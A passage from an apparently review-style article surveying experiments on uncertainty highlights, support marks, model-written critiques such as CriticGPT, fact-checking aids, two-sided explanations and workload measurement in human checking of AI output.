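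If a developer added today's uncertainty scores to a general assistant, the results would probably be closer to those of the medical experiment. The car experiment is more relevant to specialised tools, such as one that answers questions from a company's product database, where the doubtful items are numbers and users can open a reliable source with one click.

### Marks that show support instead of doubt

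Some interfaces colour parts of an answer to show where they come from, unlike the highlights discussed so far, which mark statements that may be wrong. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of colouring with a method called Highlighted Chain of Thought. The model first repeats the question with tags around its key facts, then puts matching tags around the parts of its answer that use those facts. The interface turns the tags into colours, so a reader can trace a number in the answer back to the question.

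The researchers recruited 63 students to judge whether AI answers to arithmetic word problems and questions about short passages were right. Half of the 120 answers were wrong. Each student judged ten, either all with coloured marks or all without, and had two minutes for each. They could not use outside sources or scratch paper, but everything they needed was in the question.

| | Plain output | Support marks |
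|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 62.4 | 47.3 |
| Right answers judged right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers judged wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

With doubtful claims highlighted, people were about a quarter faster and accepted slightly more of the right answers, but they caught far fewer of the wrong ones. The evidence for the drop in wrong answers caught is stronger than the evidence for the gain in right answers accepted. A rough calculation from the spread between users, assuming two equal groups, puts the drop at about 2.6 times its standard error and the gain at less than one standard error.

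Two wrong answers that people accepted suggest how readers miss errors despite the highlighting. One was to a problem about how long a fog bank takes to cover an 85-mile-wide city at 241 minutes per five miles. The model set up the calculation properly but gave 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. The facts were marked correctly, but a reader would have had to redo the multiplication to catch the error. The other was to a question about how many field goals a kicker made in the last quarter of an American football game. The model counted two and overlooked a third, which it had not marked. A reader who traced the marked facts back to the passage would have found both there.

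Nguyen and colleagues argue that the marks would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. They estimate the share of correct judgments as

P = M × H_right + (1 − M) × H_wrong

where M is the model's accuracy, and H_right and H_wrong are people's accuracy on right and wrong answers. With the measured values, support marks come out ahead whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Across 17 sets of test questions, the researchers estimate an average gain of about three percentage points.

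This measure is misleading because the purpose of checking is to catch errors. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 answers. By the formula, people would judge about 78 of the 100 correctly with plain output and about 82 with support marks. But someone who accepted every answer without reading it would judge 90 correctly. With support marks, people would miss between four and five of the ten wrong answers, compared with about three with plain output.

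The scoring of unfinished answers may exaggerate the difference. If someone ran out of time, the researchers recorded the response as a judgment that the AI was wrong, which raises scores on the AI's wrong answers and lowers them on its right ones. People with plain output were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Some of their apparent skill at catching errors could therefore be due to slowness.

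Even so, the result suggests that green marks, meant to show that a claim is well supported, can lead people to accept the whole answer, including the unmarked parts. In the car experiment, green marks did no visible harm, but the wrong figures there were marked red.

### Which designs people prefer

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, asked 208 IBM employees to rate ways of showing how well an AI answer agrees with a source text displayed next to it. Participants did not have to find the errors, so the ratings measure which designs people prefer, not whether the designs help them find errors.

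The researchers split the participants into two experiments of 104 people each. The first used an answer about films starring Beyoncé, and roughly half of its statements contradicted the source. The second used longer or more technical answers about human resources or medicine. Everyone rated a plain version first and then six marked versions of the same text. Three marked separate words and three marked whole phrases. In each set of three, one version coloured everything on a scale from red to green, one coloured only what scored below a threshold, and one added numerical scores. The table shows how easy people found it to judge the answer's accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 7.

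| Version | Film answer | HR or medical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain output | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Phrases, all coloured | 4.74 (higher) | 5.03 |
| Phrases, doubtful ones only | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Phrases, with scores | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Words, all coloured | 4.72 (higher) | 4.23 (lower) |
| Words, doubtful ones only | 4.88 (higher) | 4.44 |
| Words, with scores | 4.32 | 3.57 (lower) |

"Higher" and "lower" indicate significant differences from plain output. Do and colleagues recommend colouring every phrase, which people ranked first in both experiments. Their claim that it makes accuracy easier to judge has weaker support, because the advantage over plain output was significant only for the film answer. Word-level marks did well on the film answer, but two of the three versions did significantly worse than plain output on the other answers. The researchers suggest that the number of marks was the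 reason. The film answer had 10 marked terms, the medical answer 17 and the human resources answer 39.

The order of the ratings probably favoured the marked versions, because people had already read the text and the source before they reached them. This makes the poor ratings for word-level marks on the longer answers stronger evidence against those marks. The ratings are also consistent with complaints about clutter from programmers, translators and some participants in the medical experiment.

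The marks also raised trust. For the film answer, trust in the AI system rose from 2.6 out of 7 with plain output to between 3.2 and 3.6 with the six marked versions, even though the text contained the same false statements. The researchers think people judged the answer better with the marks, because those who had thought it accurate lowered their trust ratings after seeing them, while those who had noticed errors raised theirs. But people who give an unusually high or low first rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, so part of this pattern would appear even without the marks. The scores behind the marks were also far more accurate than a real detector's would be. The researchers wrote them by hand for the film answer and calculated them for the other answers by comparing each with a correct version.

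In the second experiment, people ranked the version that coloured every phrase ahead of the one that marked only doubtful phrases (an average rank of 2.6 against 3.6, out of seven versions). A developer who follows this preference will colour most of a typical answer green. Green can reassure readers about errors the software has missed, and no experiment has measured whether people catch more or fewer of those errors with the preferred version.

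The evidence on how much text to highlight at once shows more clearly what people dislike than what works. People find word-level highlights cluttered in longer texts, and programmers saw little use in a single score for a whole solution because it doesn't locate the error. Highlighting phrases or claims is a reasonable compromise because they match what a reader would look up, such as "opened in 1984" rather than just "in". But this argument rests on preference and convenience, and the only experiment that compared how highlights of different sizes affect people's accuracy found no difference.

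### Marks in answer products

Commercial products mostly show support for an answer and add a general warning. Nguyen and colleagues note that AI search tools from several companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, cite the web pages behind their statements. They also point to studies in which AI search tools and language models often gave misleading citations. Like the coloured marks in the student experiment, a citation signals support and may reassure people who never open it. But it can also make checking quicker, which is what made the car highlights work.

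Microsoft's design guidance, which uses the code highlights as an example, also covers doubt marks for written answers. Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting* uses the car experiment's design and repeats the warning that such measures can backfire. In the medical experiment, agreement rose with word-level marks, and developers should look for effects like this when they test such marks.

Final answers alone may not show why highlighting failed. Developers can tell which part of the process to fix if they also record whether people open a source after seeing a highlight, and whether that source answers the question. If people ignore the highlights, making them clearer or rarer may help. A better detector won't solve the problem if people check and still get the answer wrong, as many participants did with the medical questions.

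## Adding critiques, explanations and suggested corrections

A highlight shows where an output may be wrong but not how, which left some programmers in the Codex experiment unsure whether to delete the highlighted code or add to it. An interface can supply this information as text. A *critique* is a model-written statement of what is wrong in an output. An explanation gives reasons for or against an output, and a suggested correction offers a replacement.

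In the earlier sentence about the Channel Tunnel, a comment beside the shaded "1984" might read "The tunnel opened in 1994". The reader no longer has to search for the date, but now has to judge a second claim by a model. If the software instead shaded the correct "50 kilometres" and suggested 38 kilometres, roughly the length of the undersea part, a reader who accepted the suggestion would introduce an error. With only a highlight, the reader would search and confirm the original figure.

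A rough formula shows when suggested corrections do more good than harm. Let P be their precision, a the share of needed corrections that readers accept, g the share of those that are themselves right, and f the share of needless corrections that readers accept. On average, each suggestion then removes

P × a × g − (1 − P) × f

errors. Suppose half of the suggestions fall on real errors, as with several of the detectors described earlier, readers accept 90% of the needed corrections, and 90% of those are right. If readers accept only 20% of the needless ones, ten suggestions remove about three errors. If they accept 90% of those too, the text ends up slightly worse than before. The formula treats every needless correction as harmful, which is too strict for code, where a rewritten line may work as well as the old one. Even so, added text is valuable mainly if it helps readers tell good suggestions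 from bad ones.

### OpenAI's CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that writes critiques to help the people whose ratings OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT find errors. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is useful mainly for its method and its comparison of people alone, the critic alone and the two together.

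The researchers needed code with known errors to train the critic. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The programmers also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The programmers then compared several critiques of the altered code and rated whether each caught the inserted bug, whether it contained invented problems or quibbles, and how helpful it was overall. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that this model scored highly. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests. The researchers attribute this to raters disagreeing more when they had no known bug for comparison.

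Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real one, but they also contained more invented ones. Lowering a highlighting threshold involves the same trade-off. To control it, the researchers had the software generate 28 candidate critiques for each answer and choose one by its predicted rating plus an adjustable bonus for each passage it commented on.

Each comment in a critique is attached to a quoted passage, so a critique is a set of highlights with text. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function to open files only inside a permitted folder, by checking whether the file's path began with the folder's name. CriticGPT's comment was that an attacker could get around this check with a symbolic link or a similarly named folder, and that Python's "commonpath" function would be better. Every participant in the HiLDe experiment left the link weakness open. But "commonpath"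 only compares the text of two paths, so it stops the similarly named folder but doesn't stop a link unless the program has already worked out where the link leads. A programmer who accepted the whole comment might believe that both weaknesses were fixed.

Reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code. They could run the code and took about 50 minutes per answer. Some wrote from scratch, while others started from CriticGPT's critique and could keep, edit, delete or add comments. Raters then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. The code in this comparison contained errors that earlier reviewers had caught.

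| | Problems found | Invented problems and quibbles |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | fewest | fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | substantially more | most |
| People with CriticGPT | about as many as CriticGPT alone | between the other two |

Reviewers using CriticGPT mainly filtered its comments, often deleting them or keeping them unchanged and less often adding their own. This removed some of the problems the model had made up but did not add to the problems it found. McAleese and colleagues think people working without CriticGPT found fewer problems mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries.

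The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. Because the critic also chose which answers people reviewed again, the difference does not measure how much a critique helps a reviewer. Some reviewers may also have accepted criticisms they could not verify.

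The code in the study was typically short and never spanned several files. McAleese and colleagues also did not examine errors that spread across many lines, which are hard to attach to a single quoted passage. They acknowledge that the rate of invented bugs was still quite high.

### Model-written reviews in programming work

Text can narrow a reviewer's attention much as highlights can. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review small programs with planted problems such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. In each of the 72 reviews, the developer either worked without help, started from a review by GPT-4, or started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last review themselves but told the developers that an AI had produced it.

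Developers kept 89% of the issues in GPT-4's reviews. They reported more minor problems than developers without help, but not a greater number of serious ones. With either kind of prepared review, they focused on the places it mentioned, while developers without help commented on widely varying parts of the code. Even the complete review saved no time, because developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. The oracle highlights in the translation experiment also saved no time, so better detection alone may not speed up this kind of work.

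Company figures look more favourable. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), a paper on developer productivity, cites a trial with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut average review time by 23%. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved. Neither figure measures how many errors reviewers missed. Faster reviews may be less careful, and some of the resolved comments may have been about style rather than bugs.

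Some evidence suggests developers act more often on comments that contain a possible fix. *Intuition to Evidence* also describes a survey of over 22,000 AI review comments. Comments were most effective when they were concise, included code, and came at a developer's request. Tools that commented on a block of changed lines prompted more changes than tools that commented on a whole file. The survey measured whether developers changed the code, which they may also do after a wrong comment.

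At the Swedish company WirelessCar, developers tried a tool that wrote a review in advance and another that answered questions on demand. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that they generally preferred the advance review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. However, reviews written in advance narrowed attention in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues.

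*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) notes a lack of research on making AI-written reviews more transparent. Fact-checking studies provide more detailed evidence on what the added text should contain.

### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) compared nine kinds of help for people judging whether sentences from Google's Gemini were accurate. They built an AI checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the verdict's confidence score.

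On all 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the checker was right only about 60% of the time, and people did better. These sentences resemble the passages a highlighter would mark, so the experiment helps show what text should accompany a highlight. However, the raters judged single sentences, so the experiment gives no information about errors elsewhere in a text.

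About 72 people saw each version of the help. The table compares their accuracy on the 280 sentences with that of people who had no help.

| Shown to the rater | When the checker's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | better | no clear change |
| Verdict alone | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse |
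| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | better | worse |
| Two opposing cases, each with its own verdict | no clear change | no clear change |

Only the quotations with search results raised overall accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the checker was right, raters with quotations judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. When the checker was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5% without help. Quotations with reasoning and a verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the checker was right, but lowered it enough when the checker was wrong to cancel the overall gain. Jain and colleagues point out that the quotations could be correct and useful even when the checker drew the wrong conclusion from them.

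They also tested using the checker's verdict where its confidence was high and having several people vote on each remaining sentence with the help of quotations. This was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone.

In the experiment described earlier, Irons and colleagues, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, found a similar difference between evidence and explanations. On average, 30% of the extracted facts were wrong. People who checked them against the full article were slowest and reported the highest workload, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Acceptance rates, estimated here from the published averages, differed much more.

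| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The retrieved paragraphs also had a drawback, since people who saw them rejected about one right answer in six. The researchers speculate that participants tended to reject an answer when the paragraphs did not contain enough information to confirm it.

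The high acceptance of wrong answers with explanations depends partly on how the researchers produced the explanations. They gave a language model the article and the extracted answer and told it to "justify why this answer is appropriate". But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so participants had reason to treat a favourable explanation as the result of a check. For some wrong answers, the model explained why the answer was incorrect anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations.

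Explanations written this way give little information about whether an answer is right. Suppose the model defended every right answer and half of the wrong ones. Then 82% of the defended answers would be right, compared with 70% of all answers. If it defended every wrong answer too, the figure would be 70%, and the explanations would not help people spot errors. A prompt that asked whether the article supported the answer might have worked better, but the experiment did not test one. Neutral instructions would probably not remove the problem entirely, since the DeepMind checker's task was to assess accuracy, and its reasoning and verdicts still misled people when they were wrong.

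The harm also varied with the kind of answer. For short facts, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. This analysis, which Irons and colleagues call exploratory, fits the idea that readers rely on an explanation most when checking would take the most work.

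### Arguments for and against an answer

A model can also argue against an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates, chosen because they could follow an explanation but probably could not solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, four of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

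The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. The other groups each saw the answer with the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an explanation of why the answer was right, or an explanation with arguments for and against the answer.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
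| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

One-sided explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. People who saw both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. But no group did much better than guessing, and each judged only about 100 wrong answers. If the judgments were independent, the 11-point gap between the two kinds of explanation would be roughly 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could explain it.

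Participants rated the one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time and the two-sided ones 72% of the time, although they accepted the most wrong answers when given one-sided explanations.

Whether two-sided arguments make people more accurate overall depends on how often the model is right. If the rates in the table held for a more accurate model, people would make more correct judgments with the one-sided explanation once the model was right more than about 64% of the time, though they would still accept more of its wrong answers.

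This trade-off may help explain a result in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 192 people answered hard questions in conversation with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the DeepMind experiment, opposing cases also avoided overreliance without improving accuracy, and the researchers suggest that raters may have ignored these cases.

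Listing alternatives helps less than arguing against an answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show this imbalance.

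### Ranked doubts and suggested next steps

Readers of long answers also have to choose which doubtful passage to check first. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that marks doubtful items in an answer, from single words to the relation between two sentences, and lists them in order of priority. Selecting an item opens a card with a possible error, evidence that would help settle it, and a suggested response, such as searching the web, asking another model or leaving the question open.

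The researchers ranked words, sentences and longer passages using a classifier trained on about 7,000 labelled items to predict from generation signals whether a statement had factual support. For relations between statements, such as two conflicting dates, U-Lens uses a language model's confidence that the text contains a tension.

The 18 participants had to check an AI-written text before passing it to an imaginary teammate, and could make only five checks. Each person did this with U-Lens on one text and with a simpler interface on another. The simpler interface used the same classifier to label every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

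| | Support labels | U-Lens | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for the task | 28.8 | 22.3 | yes |
| Minutes from choosing a check to saving the result | 3.5 | 2.7 | yes |
| Checks spent on correct text, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 | yes |
| Judgments correct | 62.5% | 72.5% | no |
| Quality of the final note (0–5) | 2.8 | 3.6 | yes |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.6 | 3.9 | yes |
| Effort (1–7) | 5.1 | 3.9 | yes |
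| Frustration (1–7) | 3.8 | 2.6 | yes |

Participants wasted far fewer checks with U-Lens and found the work less demanding. Time pressure and participants' ratings of their own success did not differ significantly. Accuracy was higher, but that could be due to chance in such a small sample.

Mei and colleagues did not test unmarked text. They compared U-Lens with support labels on every sentence, which they chose because such labels resemble existing ways of showing confidence. The results therefore show that U-Lens was more efficient than the labels, but not that it was better than unmarked text. If the labels slowed people down or made the work harder, part of U-Lens's advantage came only from avoiding those effects.

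The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effects of the ranking and the smaller marks. Much of the reduction in wasted checks may come from the ranking, which needs no added text. But the text may also have helped in its own way, since ten participants said it helped them decide what to ask a model or what to look for on a web page. Many readers of the medical answers seem to have found this difficult. Participants did not simply follow the instructions, since they chose the main recommended action in only 43 of 90 checks.

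The number of wasted checks would probably not stay low with a stronger model. The texts came from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the researchers left out texts that were nearly free of errors. With fewer errors to find, precision would fall, as in the earlier 1,000-word example.

Eight participants found the cards too long or repetitive, and six worried that jumping between marked items fragmented their reading. When discussing an error in an unmarked sentence, one participant said "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Because everyone made exactly five checks, the study did not measure how many errors remained elsewhere.

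### When added text helps

Text that gives readers evidence they can check has the best support. For the Channel Tunnel, this would be a sentence about the opening from the operator's website, with a link, rather than just a comment that 1984 is wrong. The evidence also has to settle the question. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched GPT-4's long answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to check them and some without. Both groups became more confident in its answers, even when the answers were wrong.

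If readers cannot get such evidence, as in the exam experiment, showing them arguments both for and against the answer is reasonable. The case for including the opposing arguments is weaker, because the gains were small or limited to wrong answers. They also add to the reading, and none of these studies shows that people would keep weighing both sides through a long document.

Either kind of text can become less useful as readers improve. In a later round that Jain and colleagues ran with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the checker's full reasoning with its verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy. In the exam experiment, participants who said they knew the answer judged 80% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer,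 but 62% when they saw arguments on both sides. Few cases fell into that group, so the size of the difference is uncertain. For experienced users, it may be better to hide the text until they ask for it, as several people requested in interviews that Mei and colleagues held before designing U-Lens.

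## Whether highlighting adds to cognitive load

Few experiments on marking doubtful AI output measured how hard people found the work. Besides those already described, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared two ways of showing an AI system's uncertainty to people answering customer emails. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues gave scriptwriters coloured underlines on quotations that a language model had taken from research documents. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) covers a different change, which is showing people many AI answers instead of one.

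| Experiment | Comparison | Measure of load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Two kinds of highlight on code, against plain output | NASA-TLX, five scales (0–100) | 46.4 and 43.5 against 49.5, not significant |
| Anaya González and colleagues | HiLDe, against an ordinary coding assistant | Five workload questions (1–5) | No significant difference on any |
| Xu and colleagues | Coloured, clickable quotations, against plain ones | One question on information overload (1–7) | 2.9 against 2.2, p = 0.066 |
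| Tatasciore and colleagues | Confidence labels on advice, against none | One rating after each decision (1–10) | 4.3 against 4.4, not significant |
| Markus and colleagues | Traffic lights, against numbers | NASA-TLX (0–100) | 31.9 against 27.3, not significant |
| Mei and colleagues | U-Lens, against support labels on every sentence | NASA-TLX, scale by scale (1–7) | Lower with U-Lens on four of six scales |
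| *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* | Many answers, against one | NASA-TLX | No significant rise |
| Irons and colleagues | Retrieved paragraphs and AI explanations, against the full article | Four NASA-TLX scales (0–20) | 9.7 and 9.5 against 11.6 |
| Sarti and colleagues | Highlights on translations, against plain output | **None**, apart from one question on extra editing effort | Several translators called the highlights a distraction |

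Only the programming experiment used a workload questionnaire to compare highlighted with plain output while keeping everything else the same. HiLDe added alternatives and explanations to its highlights, and Xu and colleagues made the underlined quotations clickable. The experiments on car choices, medical questions and transcripts provide indirect evidence about effort through task times, preferences and complaints about clutter.

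### Why "no significant difference" is not "no added load"

As with accuracy in the programming experiment, a large p-value for workload is compatible with no effect, but possibly also with a considerable one. The fewer the participants and the more their ratings vary, the larger an effect has to be for the results to rule it out.

In the programming experiment, each of the 30 participants rated the work with all three versions, so the comparison between two versions depends on how much each person's ratings differ. If these differences have a standard deviation of 18 points on the 100-point scale, the standard error of the average difference is 18/√30, or 3.3 points. The standard deviation is an assumption, but it is almost exactly what two unrelated ratings would give if they had the spread that Markus and colleagues measured. An experiment of this size would then have an 80% chance of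 a significant result if the true difference were about 2.9 standard errors, or 9.5 points.

Vasconcelos and colleagues observed gaps of 3.1 points for generation probability and 6.0 for the edit model. If these were the true differences, such an experiment would probably miss both, since it would detect the smaller one about 15% of the time and the larger one about 40%.

Measured workload was lower with both kinds of highlighting than with plain output. Under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval extends 6.7 points on either side of each difference. Workload could be anywhere from 9.8 points lower to 3.6 points higher with generation-probability highlights, and from 12.7 points lower to 0.7 points higher with edit-model highlights. This is some evidence against a large added load, but the less accurate generation-probability highlights could still add a modest one. The ten-minute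 limit also affected the ratings, which makes even this evidence harder to interpret.

Researchers can use an *equivalence test* to show that two versions are equally demanding. They first choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, such as 5 points out of 100, and then test whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5.

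With 30 people and a standard deviation of 18, that interval extends about 5.6 points on either side of the observed difference. The programming experiment could therefore not have demonstrated equivalence even if the average ratings had been identical. The number of people needed for an 80% chance of success, if the true difference is zero, is approximately

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × SD² / margin²

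which is 8.57 × 18²/5², or about 111 people. The two constants come from the 5% error rate in each direction and the 80% chance of success. With 111 people the interval extends only 2.8 points either way, so an observed difference of up to 2.2 points would pass.

The number of people needed depends on the assumptions. It would be about 50 if the standard deviation were 12 and almost 200 if it were 24. A margin of 10 points would reduce the number from 111 to 28, but a 10-point rise is bigger than any gap in the table measured on the 100-point scale. If each person used only one version, as in the customer-service experiment, researchers would need roughly 110 people in each group.

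Developers may care only whether highlights make work harder. Testing only for an increase of more than 5 points would take about 80 people under the original assumption. The confidence labels that Tatasciore and colleagues tested come closest to passing such a test. Their published means and standard deviations give a 90% interval from 0.55 points lower with labels to 0.31 higher, and that upper limit is about 3.5% of the range of the 1-to-10 scale. However, each label was a couple of words beside a single recommendation, and a page with 60 shaded words gives the reader much more to process.

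### Numbers against traffic lights

In the experiment by Markus and colleagues, 104 people, about half of them students, answered emails for a fictitious company that sold Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, an AI system ranked eight prepared replies by how likely they were to fit. The researchers told participants that the system's first choice was right 80% of the time. Fifty-three people saw a decimal number beside the replies, and 51 saw a traffic light. For two emails, the first reply was wrong and the second was right, and the first carried a yellow light or a number below 0.80.

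Average task load was 27.3 with numbers and 31.9 with traffic lights. The difference was not significant (p is about 0.07, calculated from the reported t-value), and the 95% interval runs from 0.4 points lower with traffic lights to 9.6 points higher. The researchers had thought the simpler traffic-light display might reduce load, but they suggest it may have increased it because the numbers always clearly favored one option, whereas two yellow lights left the choice to the person.

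Two emails had a wrong first reply. On one, the numbers were 0.50 and 0.24, and the lights were yellow for the wrong reply and red for the right one. 96% of people with numbers answered correctly, compared with 84% of those with lights. On the other, the numbers were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. 66% of people with numbers answered correctly, compared with 88% of those with lights. Two yellow lights may have taken more work, but they also seem to have made people read both replies. With only one email of each kind, the difference could also come from the emails themselves.

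The experiment can't show whether either display added load, because nobody worked with the AI system's ranking alone. Participants also rated their task load only once, after all ten emails, so the other eight would have diluted any extra effort on the two doubtful ones. They had just answered four emails without AI help, and the researchers think relief at getting support may have affected the ratings. They call their task load findings inconclusive.

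### Where extra load can hide

Workload questionnaires measure how demanding a task felt, not how much total effort it took. If two tasks feel equally hard but one lasts 13 minutes and the other ten, the longer one takes more total effort. In the HiLDe experiment, programmers spent twice as long on each suggestion but rated mental demand almost the same, so reporting only the rating would leave out the extra effort.

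Extra checking is even harder to detect when everyone works for a fixed time. Xu and colleagues gave 26 professionals 20 minutes to develop climate-related story ideas with an AI assistant. In one version, a green, yellow or red underline showed how closely each quotation matched its source, and clicking on it opened the source at the right place. People had source documents open for an average of 192 seconds with the underlines and 105 seconds without. The difference was not significant. If it is real, the extra minute and a half came out of writing time, and neither session length nor a question about ease would reveal it.

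Their records also show how hard it is to count checks. People moved the pointer over citations about 21 times with the underlines and three or four times without, a sixfold increase that the researchers interpret as more engagement with checking. But quotations in the plain version did not respond to the pointer, and 525 of the 555 movements in the underlined version were over underlined quotations. Movements over the numbered citation badges, which both versions had, fell to about one per person with the underlines. People returned to yellow and red quotations about 3.2 times each, compared with 0.9 for green ones, which is better evidence that the colours directed attention.

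These underlines were also precise. The researchers checked all 84 yellow and red quotations by hand, and 79 (94%) were wrong. Ratings of information overload still rose, although not quite significantly, while frustration fell by a similar amount (p = 0.058) and people rated the task as easier. If the rise in overload was real, false alarms probably didn't cause it. It may have come from having more to look at on the page.

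AI help can also move effort from doing a task to checking it. Tatasciore and colleagues first had the students choose vehicles for 20 practice missions without advice. They took about 14 seconds per correct decision and rated their workload at about 4.2 out of 10. With advice that was right three times in four, they took about 11 seconds but rated their workload at about 4.4. Accuracy was about the same, at 83 to 84%. Checking someone else's calculation may be as demanding as doing one's own. The comparison is rough, since the practice always came first. Programmers with the edit model's highlights pressed 25% fewer keys than those with plain output (210 instead of 280), but the fall in workload was too small to be significant.

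Highlighting can also add work when readers have to choose which marks to check. Participants in the U-Lens experiment said that labels on every sentence marked too many as doubtful, and that they had to work out for themselves which five to check. Fifteen of the 18 said that U-Lens reduced their workload, and several credited its ranked list. One said that with it they could skip "the most basic priority ranking".

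People can keep their workload down by ignoring the extra information. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* argues that reading several answers thoroughly must take more effort than reading one, so an unchanged workload score may mean that people did not read them thoroughly. It also considers whether highlighting similar sentences across the answers, which was meant to help readers, added as much load as it removed. Readers who stop noticing uncertainty highlights will likewise report no added load, but they will also get no benefit, so workload scores need to be interpreted alongside how often people acted on the highlights.

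### What the NASA-TLX can miss

Babaei and colleagues doubt whether the questionnaire responds to differences between interfaces. A more basic objection appears in the title of a paper that *Synthetic TLX* cites, *The mathematical meaninglessness of the NASA task load index*. The objection concerns the level of measurement, meaning which calculations the ratings can support. A rating of 80 is higher than a rating of 40, but it doesn't necessarily represent twice the load, and the step from 40 to 60 may not feel the same as the step from 60 to 80.

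Averaging ratings assumes that equal steps on a scale feel equally large. Suppose one reader rates mental demand at 90 and frustration at 10, and another rates both at 45. The averages are 50 and 45, so the first reader seems to have had the harder task. But if the step from 10 to 45 feels larger than the step from 45 to 90, the second reader had the harder task. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing each scale separately, as Mei and colleagues did. Their test ranked participants by how far apart their two ratings were, so it used the order of these differences rather than their exact size. It still treats a one-point difference as the same anywhere on the scale.

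It is also unclear what the separate scales in that experiment measure. Participants rated the *physical* demand of the work significantly lower with U-Lens (3.1) than with the labels (3.9), although both tasks consisted of reading and clicking at a screen. The session with the labels was six minutes longer, which may explain the difference, or people may have given better scores on every scale to the interface they preferred. In the programming experiment, ratings depended more on whether people finished in time than on the highlights, so the ratings may mainly reflect how the task went.

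Coarse answer scales can also hide small effects. Vasconcelos and colleagues let programmers answer only in steps of 20, so each scale had six possible answers. Someone whose mental demand rose by 8 points because of the highlights might well choose the same answer as before. Moving one step on one scale changes a person's average over five scales by 4 points, which is more than the gap between plain output and the generation-probability highlights.

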